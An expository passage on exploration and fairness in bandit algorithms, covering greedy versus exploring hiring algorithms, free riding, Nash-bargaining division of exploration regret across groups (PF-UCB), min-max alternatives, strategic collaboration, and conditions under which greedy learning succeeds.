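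Recruiters at the company rejected about 95% of applicants based on their application alone, and about 90% of interviews didn't lead to a hire. Li, Raymond and Bergman trained two algorithms on the applicants whom recruiters had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Both predicted the chance that an applicant would be offered a job and accept it if interviewed. The greedy one ranked later applicants by that prediction. The exploring one, a relative of LinUCB for yes-or-no outcomes, added to the prediction 1.96 times a margin that was larger for people with unusual characteristics. Both updated after every 100 applicants and selected as many people as the recruiters had.

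| | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, 2018–19 | 13% | 34% | Unknown |
| Recruiters' choices | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Greedy algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The greedy algorithm cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the exploring algorithm, which had no diversity target, more than doubled it. Black and Hispanic applicants' share of the exploring algorithm's selections was nearly twice their share of the applicant pool, so a margin for uncertainty doesn't produce proportional representation either.

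The greedy algorithm also had the higher estimated hiring rate over these 16 months. As in the example with ten majority candidates, a company that looked only at its own results would have seen little reason to explore.

Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm's data lowered the Black and Hispanic share from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%, and raised the Asian share from 43% to 63%. Many applicants were Asian, which had kept Asian applicants' margins small. Without that feature, their education and work histories looked more unusual. Li, Raymond and Bergman also tried a greedy algorithm with a quota that matched the applicant pool, but its estimated hiring rate was only about 10%. They suggest that the quota forced it to choose minority applicants at a steady pace, whether or not strong ones had applied that week.

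### Judging applicants whom nobody interviewed

The hiring rates for the two algorithms are estimates, because both selected many people whom the recruiters had rejected. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Li, Raymond and Bergman used interviewed applicants to represent similar people who got no interview. If recruiters interviewed one in twenty applicants of a certain type, each one interviewed counted for twenty. The method works only if recruiters had no useful information that was missing from the data. This is plausible, since they never met the applicants and mostly saw the same standardised fields that were in the data. But the company made only about 200 hires in the test period, so the estimates are based on few successes.

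Two other checks avoid parts of this problem. For one, Li, Raymond and Bergman took only people who had been interviewed and ranked them twice, once by the exploring algorithm's score and once by a model of the recruiters' preferences. The company had hired 17% of the people who were in the top half of only the algorithm's ranking, and 6% of those who were in the top half of only the recruiter model's ranking.

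The other check used the random assignment of applications to recruiters, some stricter than others. If recruiters were good at spotting qualities missing from the data, the stricter ones should have had more hires per interview, but they didn't. Li, Raymond and Bergman then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter handled their application. An estimated 8.5% of those with high exploring scores were hired, compared with 6.3% of those with low scores. The standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

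Missing outcomes also limited what the algorithms could learn. Suppose the exploring algorithm picks 50 theatre graduates, but recruiters interviewed only five of them. It then learns from five results instead of 50, so its estimates stay uncertain for longer. If those five were unusually good, it also overestimates the rest. Even the observed outcomes reflect the company's own judgement, because a hire counts as a success whether or not the person does the job well. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings.

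Neither algorithm showed clear signs of learning during the 16 months, so the historical data can't show whether the greedy one was stuck. To test this, Li, Raymond and Bergman simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants, so that by the end all of them would be hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm detected the change quickly. The greedy one took much longer but eventually detected it too. Unlike the firms in Komiyama and Noda's model, it had one set of weights for everybody, with race as one feature among many, and it still selected some Black applicants. That probably gave it enough data to correct its estimates. In simulations where a minority group's quality fell instead, the exploring algorithm selected far fewer of its members once it had detected the decline.

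## Who bears the cost of exploration, and how to share it (2018 to 2025)

In the hiring model, no firm had a reason to take a chance on an uncertain candidate, because other firms would get the benefit. Learners have the same incentive to leave exploration to others wherever they can see one another's results. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, calculated how much a learner gains by doing so. Over T rounds, the regret of a learner on its own must grow like log T, but a learner that can watch another explore can keep its regret below a constant that doesn't depend on T.

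When a single system serves several groups of people, its algorithm can determine which group explores and which benefits, without anyone intending it.

### What a free rider needs to see

In Jung and colleagues' basic model, all players choose among the same arms in every round, and each arm has the same average reward for everyone. A self-reliant player learns only from its own results. The free rider also sees the self-reliant player's choices and rewards, and it divides time into epochs that double in length. At the start of epoch j, it checks whether the self-reliant player has tried every arm at least γj times, for a constant γ. If so, it picks the arm with the highest observed average reward and keeps it for the whole epoch. If not, it first makes up the missing trials itself.

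Let Δ be the gap between the best arm and the second best. Epoch j lasts 2^j rounds, so a wrong choice costs twice as much in each new epoch. But the free rider also has more data each time, and its chance of a wrong choice falls in proportion to e^(−γΔ²j/2). The expected loss in epoch j is therefore at most of order

2^j · e^(−γΔ²j/2) = e^((ln 2 − γΔ²/2) j)

The expected loss per epoch shrinks from one epoch to the next if γ is greater than 2 ln 2 / Δ², which is about 35 for a gap of 0.2. With γ = 70, it roughly halves each epoch, so the total stays finite even over infinitely many epochs. The probability that the other player has tried some arm too rarely by round t must also fall faster than 1/(log t)².

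The free rider may not need to see the rewards. It can copy whichever arm the other player has chosen most often, and its regret stays constant if that player is sufficiently unlikely to suffer large losses, as is true of players who use a standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm. Low average regret is not enough, because a player might occasionally choose a bad arm for a very long stretch, which hardly affects its average but misleads anyone who copies it.

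Free riding is harder when people differ. In the version with contexts, each player has a fixed context and each arm has its own weights, so the best arm for one player may be wrong for another. Jung and colleagues proved that the free rider can still have constant regret if its context is a weighted sum of the other players' contexts and those players try every arm often enough. The number of trials needed is proportional to the sum of the squared weights in that sum, for the same reason that imitating a reward takes more data in a direction where the contexts hardly vary.

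The free rider must know the other players' contexts as well as their rewards. Suppose the free rider's context is 1, one arm always gives a reward of 0, and a second arm gives another player an average reward of −1/3. If that player's context is 1, the second arm's weight is −1/3 and the free rider should avoid it. If that player's context is −1, the weight is +1/3 and the free rider should choose it. The player's choices and rewards look the same in both cases, so a free rider who can't see the context has to explore for itself, and its regret grows like log T again. Jung and colleagues proved a similar result for a free rider who sees contexts and choices but not rewards.

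### Why the lowest total regret falls on one group

Baek and Farias asked the same question about groups within one system instead of separate players. In their basic model, one person from a randomly chosen group arrives in each round. Each group has a fixed list of arms, and some arms appear on more than one list. An arm's average reward is the same for everyone who can receive it, and the system learns from all the results.

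Their simplest example has two groups and three arms. With the following rewards, arm 1 is the inferior option for both groups:

| Arm | Average reward | Available to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | A and B |
| 2 | 0.5 | A only |
| 3 | 0.7 | B only |

Individual rewards vary around these averages with a variance of 1. For simplicity, suppose the system already knows the averages for arms 2 and 3 and has to learn only about arm 1.

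The number of times the system must try arm 1 depends on which group it is serving. For group A, it must rule out the possibility that arm 1's true average reward is above 0.5. If that were true, n trials would still produce an average as low as 0.3 with a probability of roughly e^(−n(0.5 − 0.3)²/2), or e^(−0.02n). A system that wrongly stopped trying arm 1 would lose reward in every later round that served group A, so it must keep this probability down to about 1/T, which takes log T / 0.02 = 50 log T trials. For group B, the threshold is 0.7, so the probability becomes roughly e^(−0.08n) and 12.5 log T trials are enough.

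Each trial adds 0.2 to A's regret and 0.4 to B's. If the groups learned separately, A's regret would be 50 × 0.2 × log T = 10 log T, and B's would be 12.5 × 0.4 × log T = 5 log T. Over a million rounds, log T is 13.8, so the long-run formula gives about 138 for A and 69 for B.

When the groups share data, 50 log T trials of arm 1 are enough for both. The total regret is 10 if A makes all of them and 20 if B does. The plan with the least total regret therefore gives every trial to A, whose regret is 10, the same as it would have been without B. B's regret falls from 5 to 0, so B gets the entire benefit of sharing data.

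Baek and Farias proved that this happens in general. They consider every policy whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on all problems of this kind. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take an arm that is not the best option for any group that can use it. Each of these groups needs a minimum number of trials to rule it out, and the group with the lowest best reward needs the most, because its best arm is the closest competitor.
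2. The same group loses the least per trial, for the same reason. Total regret is therefore lowest if this group makes all the required trials.
3. KL-UCB, a refined upper-confidence-bound algorithm, achieves this minimum in the long run. Every other regret-optimal policy must match it, which is possible only if the other groups make a negligible share of the trials.
4. Now take the group with the lowest best reward in the whole system. Any arm that is inferior for this group is also inferior for everyone else who can use it, so no other group supplies data on it as a by-product of its ordinary choices. The group has to make as many trials of each inferior arm as it would alone, and it gains nothing from sharing.

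The theorem applies only when one group's best reward is strictly lower than every other group's. If one group's best reward is strictly higher than every other group's, that group incurs no regret from shared arms, apart from terms that grow more slowly than log T.

Step 3 is striking because KL-UCB has no instruction to burden anyone. An arm's score is its average plus a margin of about √(2 log t / n). The system tries arm 1 on group A when the arm's score rises above 0.5, and on group B only when it rises above 0.7. The margin widens very slowly between trials, so each time the score passes 0.5, a trial on a member of A brings it back down well before it reaches 0.7. By round 10,000, arm 1 has had about 50 log(10,000), or 460, trials. Ignoring random error, if the system then stopped trying it on A, the score would not reach 0.7 until log t had quadrupled, at round 10¹⁶.

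In Baek and Farias's 3,000-round simulation, B's regret under KL-UCB hardly rose after about round 200, while A's kept growing. So the imbalance appears early, at least when the gaps are as large as theirs (0.5 and 0.7).

These formulas do not depend on group size. Group A's regret is 10 log T whether it makes up half of the population or a twentieth, because ruling out arm 1 takes the same number of trials. The average loss per member is therefore larger in a smaller group. Over a million rounds, group A's total regret is about 138, which averages about 0.0003 per person if A has 500,000 members and 0.003 if it has 50,000.

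There is no exploration regret to divide if the shared arm is some group's best option. If arm 1 were A's best option but still worse than arm 3, members of A would receive it anyway, and B would learn about it without adding to A's regret. Varied contexts can also allow learning without extra regret. Baek and Farias extended their framework to linear contextual bandits, where a regret-optimal policy again explores with the people for whom exploring adds the least regret. They left open the question of how to tell, in general, which group that will be.

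### Dividing the burden by bargaining

To decide what a fair division would be, Baek and Farias turned to a theory that John Nash published in 1950. In a bargaining problem, several parties can agree on any feasible outcome, and if they fail to agree, each falls back on a known alternative. Here the alternative is the regret a group would have if it learned alone, and its gain from an agreement is the reduction in that regret. Nash proposed four conditions for a fair outcome:

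- **Pareto optimality.** No other outcome makes one party better off without making another worse off.
- **Symmetry.** Parties in identical positions gain equally.
- **Invariance to units.** Measuring one party's outcome on a different scale, or from a different zero point, does not change the agreement.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing outcomes that nobody chose does not change the agreement.

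Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four, which is to maximise the product of the gains. That is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms:

Σ log(regret alone − regret when sharing), summed over groups

The logarithm goes to minus infinity as a gain approaches zero, so an outcome that leaves one group with no gain gets the worst possible score. In the example, every regret-optimal policy gets that score.

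The Nash split follows from one unknown. Let q be the share of the 50 log T trials that B makes. In units of log T, A's regret is 10(1 − q), so it gains 10q. B's regret is 50q × 0.4 = 20q, so it gains 5 − 20q. The product of the gains is

10q(5 − 20q) = 50q − 200q²

which is largest at q = 1/8. B makes an eighth of the trials, A's regret is 8.75 and B's is 2.5. Compared with learning alone, A gains 1.25 and B gains 2.5.

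This division is far from equal, since A still bears 78% of the total regret. A could gain at most 2.5 without leaving B worse off than alone, and B could gain at most 5 without leaving A worse off than alone. The Nash rule gives each group half of its maximum. A gains less because a trial that adds only 0.2 to A's regret would add 0.4 to B's. Moving another hundredth of the trials from A to B would raise A's gain by 0.1 and lower B's by 0.2, a change of 8% in each case. The Nash solution is the point where these percentages are equal, which is why economists and engineers also call it proportional fairness.

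The third condition means that the Nash split is the same whether an organisation measures each group's total regret or its regret per member. The fourth condition is more contentious. In 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it with the requirement that a party should not lose when the available options improve in its favour. Their rule gives the same split as Nash's in this example because both groups already receive the same fraction of their maximum gain. The two rules can differ when there are more groups or a more complicated set of outcomes.

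### How PF-UCB keeps to the agreed shares

The calculation above used the true rewards, which a real system doesn't have. Baek and Farias's algorithm, PF-UCB (for "proportionally fair"), estimates the shares as it learns. Each round runs as follows:

1. Compute the upper confidence bound of every arm, and list the arms that have the highest bound for at least one group.
2. Use the current reward estimates to work out what share of each inferior arm's trials each group should make under the Nash solution.
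3. When a person arrives, look for a listed arm that is available to them and of which their group has made no more than its target share of the trials so far. If there is one, choose it.
4. Otherwise, choose the available arm with the highest estimated reward.

In the example, arm 1 joins the list when its upper confidence bound rises above 0.5, because it then has the highest bound for A. Members of B can then try it too, although B's own bounds would never have led the system to give it to them. If B has made less than an eighth of the trials so far, the next member of B receives arm 1. If A has made more than seven-eighths, members of A get arm 2 until someone from B arrives.

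Baek and Farias proved that PF-UCB reaches the highest possible Nash score in the long run on every problem in their basic model. The proof uses three facts. First, choices made in step 4 add regret of order only log log T. Second, the confidence bounds keep trials of each inferior arm to the minimum. Third, once the reward estimates are accurate, the estimated shares are close to the true ones, so the trials divide in the right proportions. The third was the hard one to prove, because the optimisation problem can have several solutions. The algorithm always takes the solution with the smallest sum of squares so that it doesn't jump between them.

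### The price of fairness

Spreading exploration more evenly raises total regret, because some of the trials go to people for whom each trial adds more regret. In the example, the total rises from 10 to 11.25. Compared with separate learning, sharing data reduces total regret by 5 units under the regret-optimal policy and by 3.75 under the Nash solution, so the Nash solution gives up a quarter of the possible reduction. Baek and Farias call this fraction the price of fairness.

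For G groups, they proved that it is at most

1 − r (2√G − 1) / G

Each group has a maximum gain, which is the most it could gain without leaving any other group worse off than alone, and r is the smallest of these maximums divided by the largest. In the example r is 2.5/5 = 0.5, and the bound allows a price of up to 54%, about twice the actual one. With a hundred groups and r = 1, the bound allows up to 81%. As the number of groups G grows, the share of the saving guaranteed to survive falls like 1/√G, more slowly than the 1/G under a rule that maximises the smallest gain. If every arm is available either to all groups or to just one, the price under the Nash solution is at most 50%.

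The price of fairness may typically be much lower. When Baek and Farias generated random problems in which each group had access to each of ten arms with probability one half, the median price was 7.3% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. When one group instead had access to every arm and shared a different inferior arm with each of the others, the median rose from 33% with three groups to 52% with fifty. The pattern of access therefore matters more than the number of groups. In the 3,000-round simulation, PF-UCB had 4.7% more total regret than KL-UCB, and the price of fairness was 6.5%.

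### Warfarin doses by race and age

Baek and Farias applied the contextual version of their framework to records of about 5,700 patients who had taken warfarin, the blood thinner also used in Bastani and colleagues' tests. The arms were low, medium and high doses, and the context was age, weight, use of another drug and two genetic markers. They gave each feature only two values to keep the computation manageable.

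This was a calculation from a fitted model, and no patient received a dose because of it. Baek and Farias fitted a linear model to the full dataset, treated its coefficients as the truth and computed each group's long-run regret. They did this for separate learning, for a regret-optimal policy and for the Nash solution. The figures for three race groups, labelled A, B and C in the dataset, are in units of log T:

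| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret if each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Regret under the regret-optimal policy | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Regret under the Nash solution | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |
| Gain under the regret-optimal policy | 23.7 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 100.4 |
| Gain under the Nash solution | 25.6 | 49.4 | 24.6 | 99.6 |

Under the regret-optimal policy, group C bears 90% of all regret and gains only 7.6 from sharing data, against 69.2 for group B. The Nash solution more than triples C's gain to 24.6, while the total gain falls by just 0.8%. Almost all of the cost falls on group B, which still does far better than it would alone. (The paper's discussion names B as the group whose gain rises, but its own figures show that it is C.)

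Dividing the patients by age made less difference. The gain for patients under 70 rose from 13.1 to 15.4 and the gain for older patients fell from 54.9 to 48.7, which lowered the total by about 6%. Baek and Farias attribute the contrast to the model's features, which include age but not race. A younger and an older patient therefore never have the same context, and results from one help the other only through the shared weights. Patients of different races often have identical contexts, so the system can learn the right dose for a context from any of them, which leaves more freedom over who explores.

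To keep to the Nash shares, the system must use each patient's race when choosing a dose. Two patients with the same age, weight, medication and genetic markers can then have different chances of receiving a dose that the system is still testing, purely because of their race. Some hospitals might find this difference in treatment harder to defend than the imbalance it corrects, and it may be illegal.

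As in Bastani and colleagues' tests, every wrong dose counts the same, and the figures describe only the long run. They show that the burden of exploration can be divided much more evenly among groups with very little increase in the total, but they don't predict what would happen in a clinic.

### Protecting the group with the largest loss

Blanchard and Goyal aim to minimize the worst-off group's regret, which leads to a different split. This min-max idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that institutions should be judged by how they treat the worst off.

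This goal equalises the two regrets for the long-run figures in the example, so 10(1 − q) = 20q, which gives q = 1/3. The table compares this split with the others and with a rule that gives both groups the same gain.

| Rule | A's regret | B's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learning | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Lowest total regret | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Nash bargaining | 8.75 | 2.5 | 11.25 |
| Equal gains | 8.33 | 3.33 | 11.67 |
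| Lowest maximum regret | 6.67 | 6.67 | 13.33 |

Under the last rule, B does worse than its 5 alone, because the rule ignores what each group could achieve without the other. Blanchard and Goyal's guarantee that pooling data does no harm covers only the hardest problem for the worst-off group, so some groups may not benefit on some problems.

Their algorithm, Col-UCB, first tries every arm a set number of times. It then keeps a list of arms that might still be the best for some group, according to their confidence intervals. In each round it solves a linear program to decide how often each group should try each of these arms. The program maximises the trial rate of the least-explored arm while capping every group's expected loss in that round. The cap is the same for all groups and equals the width of the confidence margin for the arm with the fewest trials, so it tightens as the data accumulate.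 When a group is not exploring, it takes the arm with the highest estimated reward.

Suppose the cap in the example has fallen to 0.12 and the estimates are accurate. B can rule out arm 1, because arm 1 could be worth at most 0.42 and arm 3 is worth at least 0.58. Arm 1 could still be best for A, since arm 2 might be worth as little as 0.38, so B continues to help by trying arm 1. B loses 0.4 on each trial, so it may try arm 1 in up to 30% of rounds, while A loses only 0.2 and may try it in up to 60%.

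Blanchard and Goyal also worked out when this kind of help reduces the worst-off group's regret. A rough calculation explains their main rate:

1. Suppose one group has two arms that differ by ε. Telling them apart takes about 1/ε² trials.
2. N other groups can also use these arms, but have much better options, so each trial costs them about 1. If they split the work evenly, each loses about 1/(Nε²).
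3. If the helpers don't resolve differences smaller than ε, the first group may lose up to ε in every round, or εT in total.
4. The larger of these two losses is smallest when they are equal, which happens at ε = 1/(NT)^(1/3). Both are then T^(2/3) / N^(1/3).

A group with two arms can limit its regret to about √T on its own. Help improves on that only if N, the number of helping groups for each arm, is greater than √T. With a million rounds, N must exceed 1,000, and halving the regret from 1,000 to 500 takes 8,000 helping groups for each arm. Ten groups with identical lists of arms do much better, because an arm that is nearly the best for one of them is nearly the best for all, so trying it adds very little regret. Shared exploration should therefore help less in a system that combines groups with very different alternatives, at least on the hardest problems.

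Col-UCB adapts to easier problems. Its regret depends on how many groups share the arms that are close to the best for at least one group, and clearly inferior arms soon stop affecting it. Blanchard and Goyal proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better on a given problem without doing worse on another that differs in a single arm. However, the constants are large, and Blanchard and Goyal did not try to optimise them. With ten groups, five arms and a million rounds, the algorithm as written would try each arm about 15,500 times before solving its first linear program.

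### When groups can walk away

Hospitals and companies can set up their own learning systems, which patients usually can't, so a division of exploration among them is workable only if each participant prefers it to learning alone. In the example, group A would do no worse by leaving a regret-optimal system, and group B would do better by leaving one that equalised regret.

Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, found a harsher version of the problem in data collection. Several organisations want to estimate the same quantity, and each pays a different price per observation. The total cost is lowest when the organisation with the lowest price collects all the data. With three organisations, that collector's combined cost from collecting data and from errors in the estimate is 15% higher than if it worked alone. With a hundred,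 it is about five times as high. If the arrangement must also leave nobody worse off than working alone, the collector in their example just breaks even, so it still has no real reason to join. Clinton and colleagues therefore also considered Nash bargaining and other bargaining rules, which give every participant a share of the benefit. Because an organisation could submit invented data, their mechanism compares each submission with the others and returns less accurate information to anyone whose data don't match.

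Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, dealt with free riding in bandits directly. Their mechanism, CAOS, uses access to information as the only incentive. In every round, participants first reveal which arms they chose. Those who followed the agreed plan then exchange their results, and anyone who didn't is shut out from then on. If participants exchanged results first, one of them could take the best-looking arm, collect everyone else's findings and leave. A participant who expects to do no better by staying than by learning alone drops out. Nobody can gain by being the only one to break the rules, provided that participants can verify one another's choices and rewards.

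Barnea and colleagues also show how participants can abandon an unfair plan one by one. Suppose a hundred participants would each have a regret of 100 alone. Under a joint plan, one of them, picked at random, has a regret of 200, and the other 99 have about 2 each. The average is about 4, so everyone would want to join before the draw. But the person picked does better by leaving. The plan then picks another, who also leaves, and so on until everyone is learning alone with a regret of 100. This can't happen when the plan gives everyone the same arm in each round, and m participants who follow an upper-confidence-bound algorithm then each have about 1/m of the regret they would have alone.

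Another option is to pay participants for exploring. *Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2025) uses a central controller that compensates participants after they try an arm and charges the others for any result that is shared. The participants who lose least by exploring could then do most of it. Payment is a less natural remedy when exploring harms a patient's health.

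### Choosing a standard of fairness

Baek and Farias write that whether it is acceptable to explore mainly with certain groups depends entirely on the application. For headlines or advertisements, where each loss is tiny, minimizing total regret is a reasonable goal. Nash bargaining suits hospitals or firms that could learn alone because, whenever possible, it gives each one a reason to take part. It is harder to justify for groups of patients within one hospital, because they have no separate system to fall back on, so the regret they would have had alone is hypothetical.

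A public authority that serves everyone might prefer to limit the largest loss, particularly if mistakes cause serious harm. It would then have to decide whether to count losses by group or by person. If A made up a tenth of the population in the example, equalising regret per person would give A a regret of 1.8 and B a regret of 16.4, more than three times what B would have alone. The Nash split would still be 8.75 for A and 2.5 for B, but each member of A would have about 32 times as much regret as each member of B.

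All of these rules treat each group's options as fixed, so even after the system has learned everything, members of A receive 0.5 on average and members of B 0.7. Baek and Farias regard unequal access to good arms as a separate issue because it would exist even if nobody had to explore.

Groups are also not the only way to divide the people affected. The first patients in a trial bear more of the risk than later ones, whichever group they belong to. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, treat each round as a separate person and replace the ordinary average of expected rewards with a more general one:

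M_p = ((m₁^p + m₂^p + … + m_T^p) / T)^(1/p)

Here m_t is the reward that person t can expect before the algorithm makes any random choices, and p sets how much weight goes to those who do badly. If half the people can expect 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the ordinary average (p = 1) is 0.5. As p approaches 0, the formula gives 0.4, which corresponds to Nash's rule. At p = −1 it gives 0.32, and as p falls further it approaches 0.2, the expected reward of the worse-off half.

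Sarkar and colleagues proved that a moderately strict standard adds little regret. For p between 1 and −1, the best achievable regret on this measure is of order √(k/T) with k arms, ignoring logarithms, the same as for the ordinary average. Below −1 it rises to order √(k^|p| / T). With ten arms and a million people, that is about 0.003 at p = −1, 0.01 at p = −2 and 0.1 at p = −4, ignoring constants. Regret rises because the first people arrive before anyone knows which arm is good, and a strict standard weights their low expected rewards heavily. The algorithm that achieves these rates, UCB-HARE, first looks for any arm whose expected reward is clearly above zero. It then pairs each further risky trial with a trial of that arm, so that nobody's expected reward falls close to zero while the search for the best arm continues.

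## What decides whether greedy learning succeeds (2020 to 2025)

The question of who should explore arises only when greedy learning is not good enough. In certain models, either covariate diversity or random noise in the contexts is enough for greedy learning to succeed, but it may still succeed in a population that has neither. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) determined exactly when greedy learning succeeds in problems with finitely many possibilities.

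### False models that never meet contrary evidence

In the simplest version, the learner starts with a finite list F of reward functions, one of which, f*, is the true one. Each function f gives an expected reward f(a) for every arm a. The list expresses what the learner knows in advance, for example that rewards are linear. After each round, the learner finds the function in F that best fits all past rewards by least squares, then picks the arm with the highest expected reward under that function.

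A wrong function does no lasting harm if it leads the learner to an arm whose rewards contradict it. The dangerous kind is what Slivkins and colleagues call a decoy. This is a function f_dec whose best arm, a_dec, satisfies

f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*)

where a* is the arm that is truly best. A learner that settles on the decoy keeps choosing a_dec, and the rewards keep matching the prediction.

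A problem without a decoy is "self-identifiable", which means that knowing an inferior arm's exact mean reward is enough to show that it is inferior. Formally, if arm a is not the best under f*, then it is not the best under any f in F with f(a) = f*(a).

Slivkins and colleagues give an example with two arms and two possible reward functions. Arm 2 has a mean reward of 1 under both functions, while arm 1 has a mean reward of 2 under one and 0.5 under the other. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the learner starts with one trial of each arm. Only arm 1's data can distinguish the functions, and least squares chooses the first if arm 1's average reward is above 1.25 and the second if it is below.

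- If arm 1 is really worth 0.5, a lucky first reward may lead the learner to choose it. More trials then pull its average down towards 0.5, and the learner moves to arm 2, which is correct.
- If arm 1 is really worth 2, its first reward still falls below 1.25 about 23% of the time. The learner then chooses arm 2 forever and loses 1 in every round. Four initial trials of arm 1 would reduce this risk to 7%, and ten would reduce it to 1%.

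The lender that turned away a whole group after one default had also settled on a decoy. Declining an applicant earns the lender nothing whether or not the group's loans are profitable, so its records remain consistent with the false belief that they are unprofitable.

### Why the condition is both sufficient and necessary

Let K be the number of arms, and let Γ be the smallest nonzero difference between f* and any other function on the list, over all arms. If there is no decoy, greedy regret after t rounds is at most of order (K/Γ)² log t, plus whatever the initial trials cost. The proof has four steps:

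1. Measure each function's misfit by the squared distance between its prediction and an arm's average reward, multiplied by the number of trials and added up over the arms. With high probability, the misfit of f* is at most of order K log t.
2. Suppose the learner has tried an inferior arm a many more than K log t / Γ² times. The arm's average is then within Γ/2 of its true mean, so any function that is wrong about a misses the average by at least Γ/2. Its misfit is larger than that of f*, and least squares rejects it.
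3. The function that the learner selects must therefore be right about a. Since there is no decoy, a is also inferior under that function, and the learner does not choose it.
4. Each inferior arm thus receives at most of order K log t / Γ² trials, and there are fewer than K such arms.

For the other half, suppose a decoy exists and the learner starts with one trial of each arm. The decoy always fits best if the first trial of every arm except a_dec lands within Γ/2 of the decoy's prediction and the average for a_dec stays within Γ/2 of its true mean in every later round (with Γ now measured from the decoy). These two events are independent because they concern different arms, and each has a positive probability. Expected regret therefore grows in proportion to t.

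The theorem's lower bound on the probability of failure can be tiny. It is of order e^(−K/Γ²), with an unknown constant in the exponent, so for two arms and Γ = 0.1 the exponent has a magnitude of order 200. The theorem proves that greedy learning can fail but doesn't show that failure is common. In the two-function example, greedy learning fails 23% of the time, so the general bound can be very loose.

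Slivkins and colleagues have only a partial answer for real linear models, which allow infinitely many weights. Greedy learning succeeds if knowing an inferior arm's value to within some margin ε is enough to show that it is inferior. It can fail if some decoy is still an allowed model after any small change to its weights. Problems between these two cases are still open.

### Two linear examples with contexts

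With contexts, a decoy is a reward function whose best policy is worse than the true best policy, but which gives the correct reward for the arm its best policy picks in each context. The rest of the result carries over, but the regret bound gains a factor of 1/p₀, where p₀ is the probability of the rarest context. If the rarest combination of features belongs to one person in 10,000, the factor is 10,000.

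Variation across arms can rule out decoys without random noise. Suppose two arms share a θ with two weights, and in each round each arm independently has context (1, 0) or (0, 1). When both arms have context (1, 0), either choice gives data on the first weight, and when both have (0, 1), either choice gives data on the second. Every policy therefore learns θ. Slivkins and colleagues proved this for any finite set of contexts in which each arm's own contexts span all d directions and every combination across arms can occur. The contexts can all be very close together, which helps explain why small noise was enough in the 2018 theorems.

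Now suppose that arm 1 has context (x, 0), where x varies from person to person between −1 and 1, arm 2 always has context (0, 1), and the true weights are θ = (0.5, 1). Arm 2 is always worth 1, and arm 1 is worth at most 0.5. A greedy learner with the false estimate (0.5, −1) values arm 2 at −1 and arm 1 at −0.5 or more, so it always picks arm 1. Because arm 1's context varies only in the first coordinate, the learner can estimate the first weight perfectly but gets no information about the second.

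Many other kinds of model usually have decoys. Slivkins and colleagues found them for almost all linear problems without contexts, and for almost all problems in which the learner assumes only that similar people and similar arms give similar rewards. Such a learner cannot use results from one part of the population to correct its estimates for a distant part, however varied the contexts are.

### Where greedy learning succeeds, so do other methods

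The absence of a decoy also helps algorithms other than the greedy one. Slivkins and colleagues proved that, without a decoy, every algorithm has sublinear regret if it avoids policies whose rewards it already knows and which the data have shown, with high confidence, to be inferior. This requirement is mild, since an algorithm may keep picking a poor arm as long as the data leave open the possibility that it is the best one. A learner that picks at random in a tenth of all rounds forever doesn't meet it, because it keeps picking arms already known to be inferior.

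Greedy learning therefore succeeds because the problem is easy, but "easy" here means only that the average loss per person tends to zero. Algorithms can still differ greatly in how fast that loss falls. The easy problems are also not the ones where the best possible algorithm has the least regret. In the two-function example, when arm 1 is worth 2, choosing it gives the highest reward and reveals which function is correct. An ideal learner then loses almost nothing in the long run, yet greedy learning fails. Greedy learning succeeds when arm 1 is worth 0.5, even though an ideal learner has to keep giving up some reward to try that arm.

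### Constant terms and group labels

Covariate diversity requires people on each side of every possible cut to vary in every direction. To see what a group label does to it, let each person's context be X = (g, z). Here g is 1 for members of a minority that makes up 5% of the population and 0 for everyone else, and z is an independent standard normal number. Choose u = (−1, 0). Then u · X = −g, which is at least 0 only when g = 0, so the cut excludes every member of the minority. What remains is

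E[ X Xᵀ · 1{u · X ≥ 0} ] = a matrix with 0 and 0.95 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Its smallest eigenvalue is 0, so the condition fails. This cut describes a learner that underrates arm 1 for the minority. The learner never assigns arm 1 to a minority member, so it gets plenty of data on how z affects arm 1's reward but none on how minority membership affects it.

If z also affects the choice, a few members may receive arm 1. With u = (−c, 1), a member receives it only when z is at least c, which is true of 2.3% of members when c = 2 and 0.13% when c = 3. In a population of one million that includes 50,000 members, about 67 members would receive arm 1 at c = 3, and probably none would at c = 5.

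The condition fails whenever no feature can be negative, and the constant term is one case of this. If every entry of u is −1, only people whose features are all zero can remain, and they contribute nothing. Age, weight, income, counts of past visits and 0/1 indicators all have this problem in their usual form.

Recoding the group label can help, since Bastani and colleagues show that features coded as +1 and −1 can satisfy the condition. If members have g = +1 and others have g = −1, the cut that excludes members leaves people whose label still has a square of 1. Without a constant in the model, however, membership must raise an arm's reward by exactly as much as non-membership lowers it. Adding a constant removes that restriction, but the condition fails again because the cut u = (−1, −1) leaves only people with the same context, (1, −1).

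Even where the recoding is legitimate, small groups weaken the guarantee. In the example with z, λ₀ is 0.5 for two groups of equal size but at most 0.05 when one group makes up 5%. The regret bound contains a factor of 1/λ₀², so the bound is at least 100 times larger in the second case.

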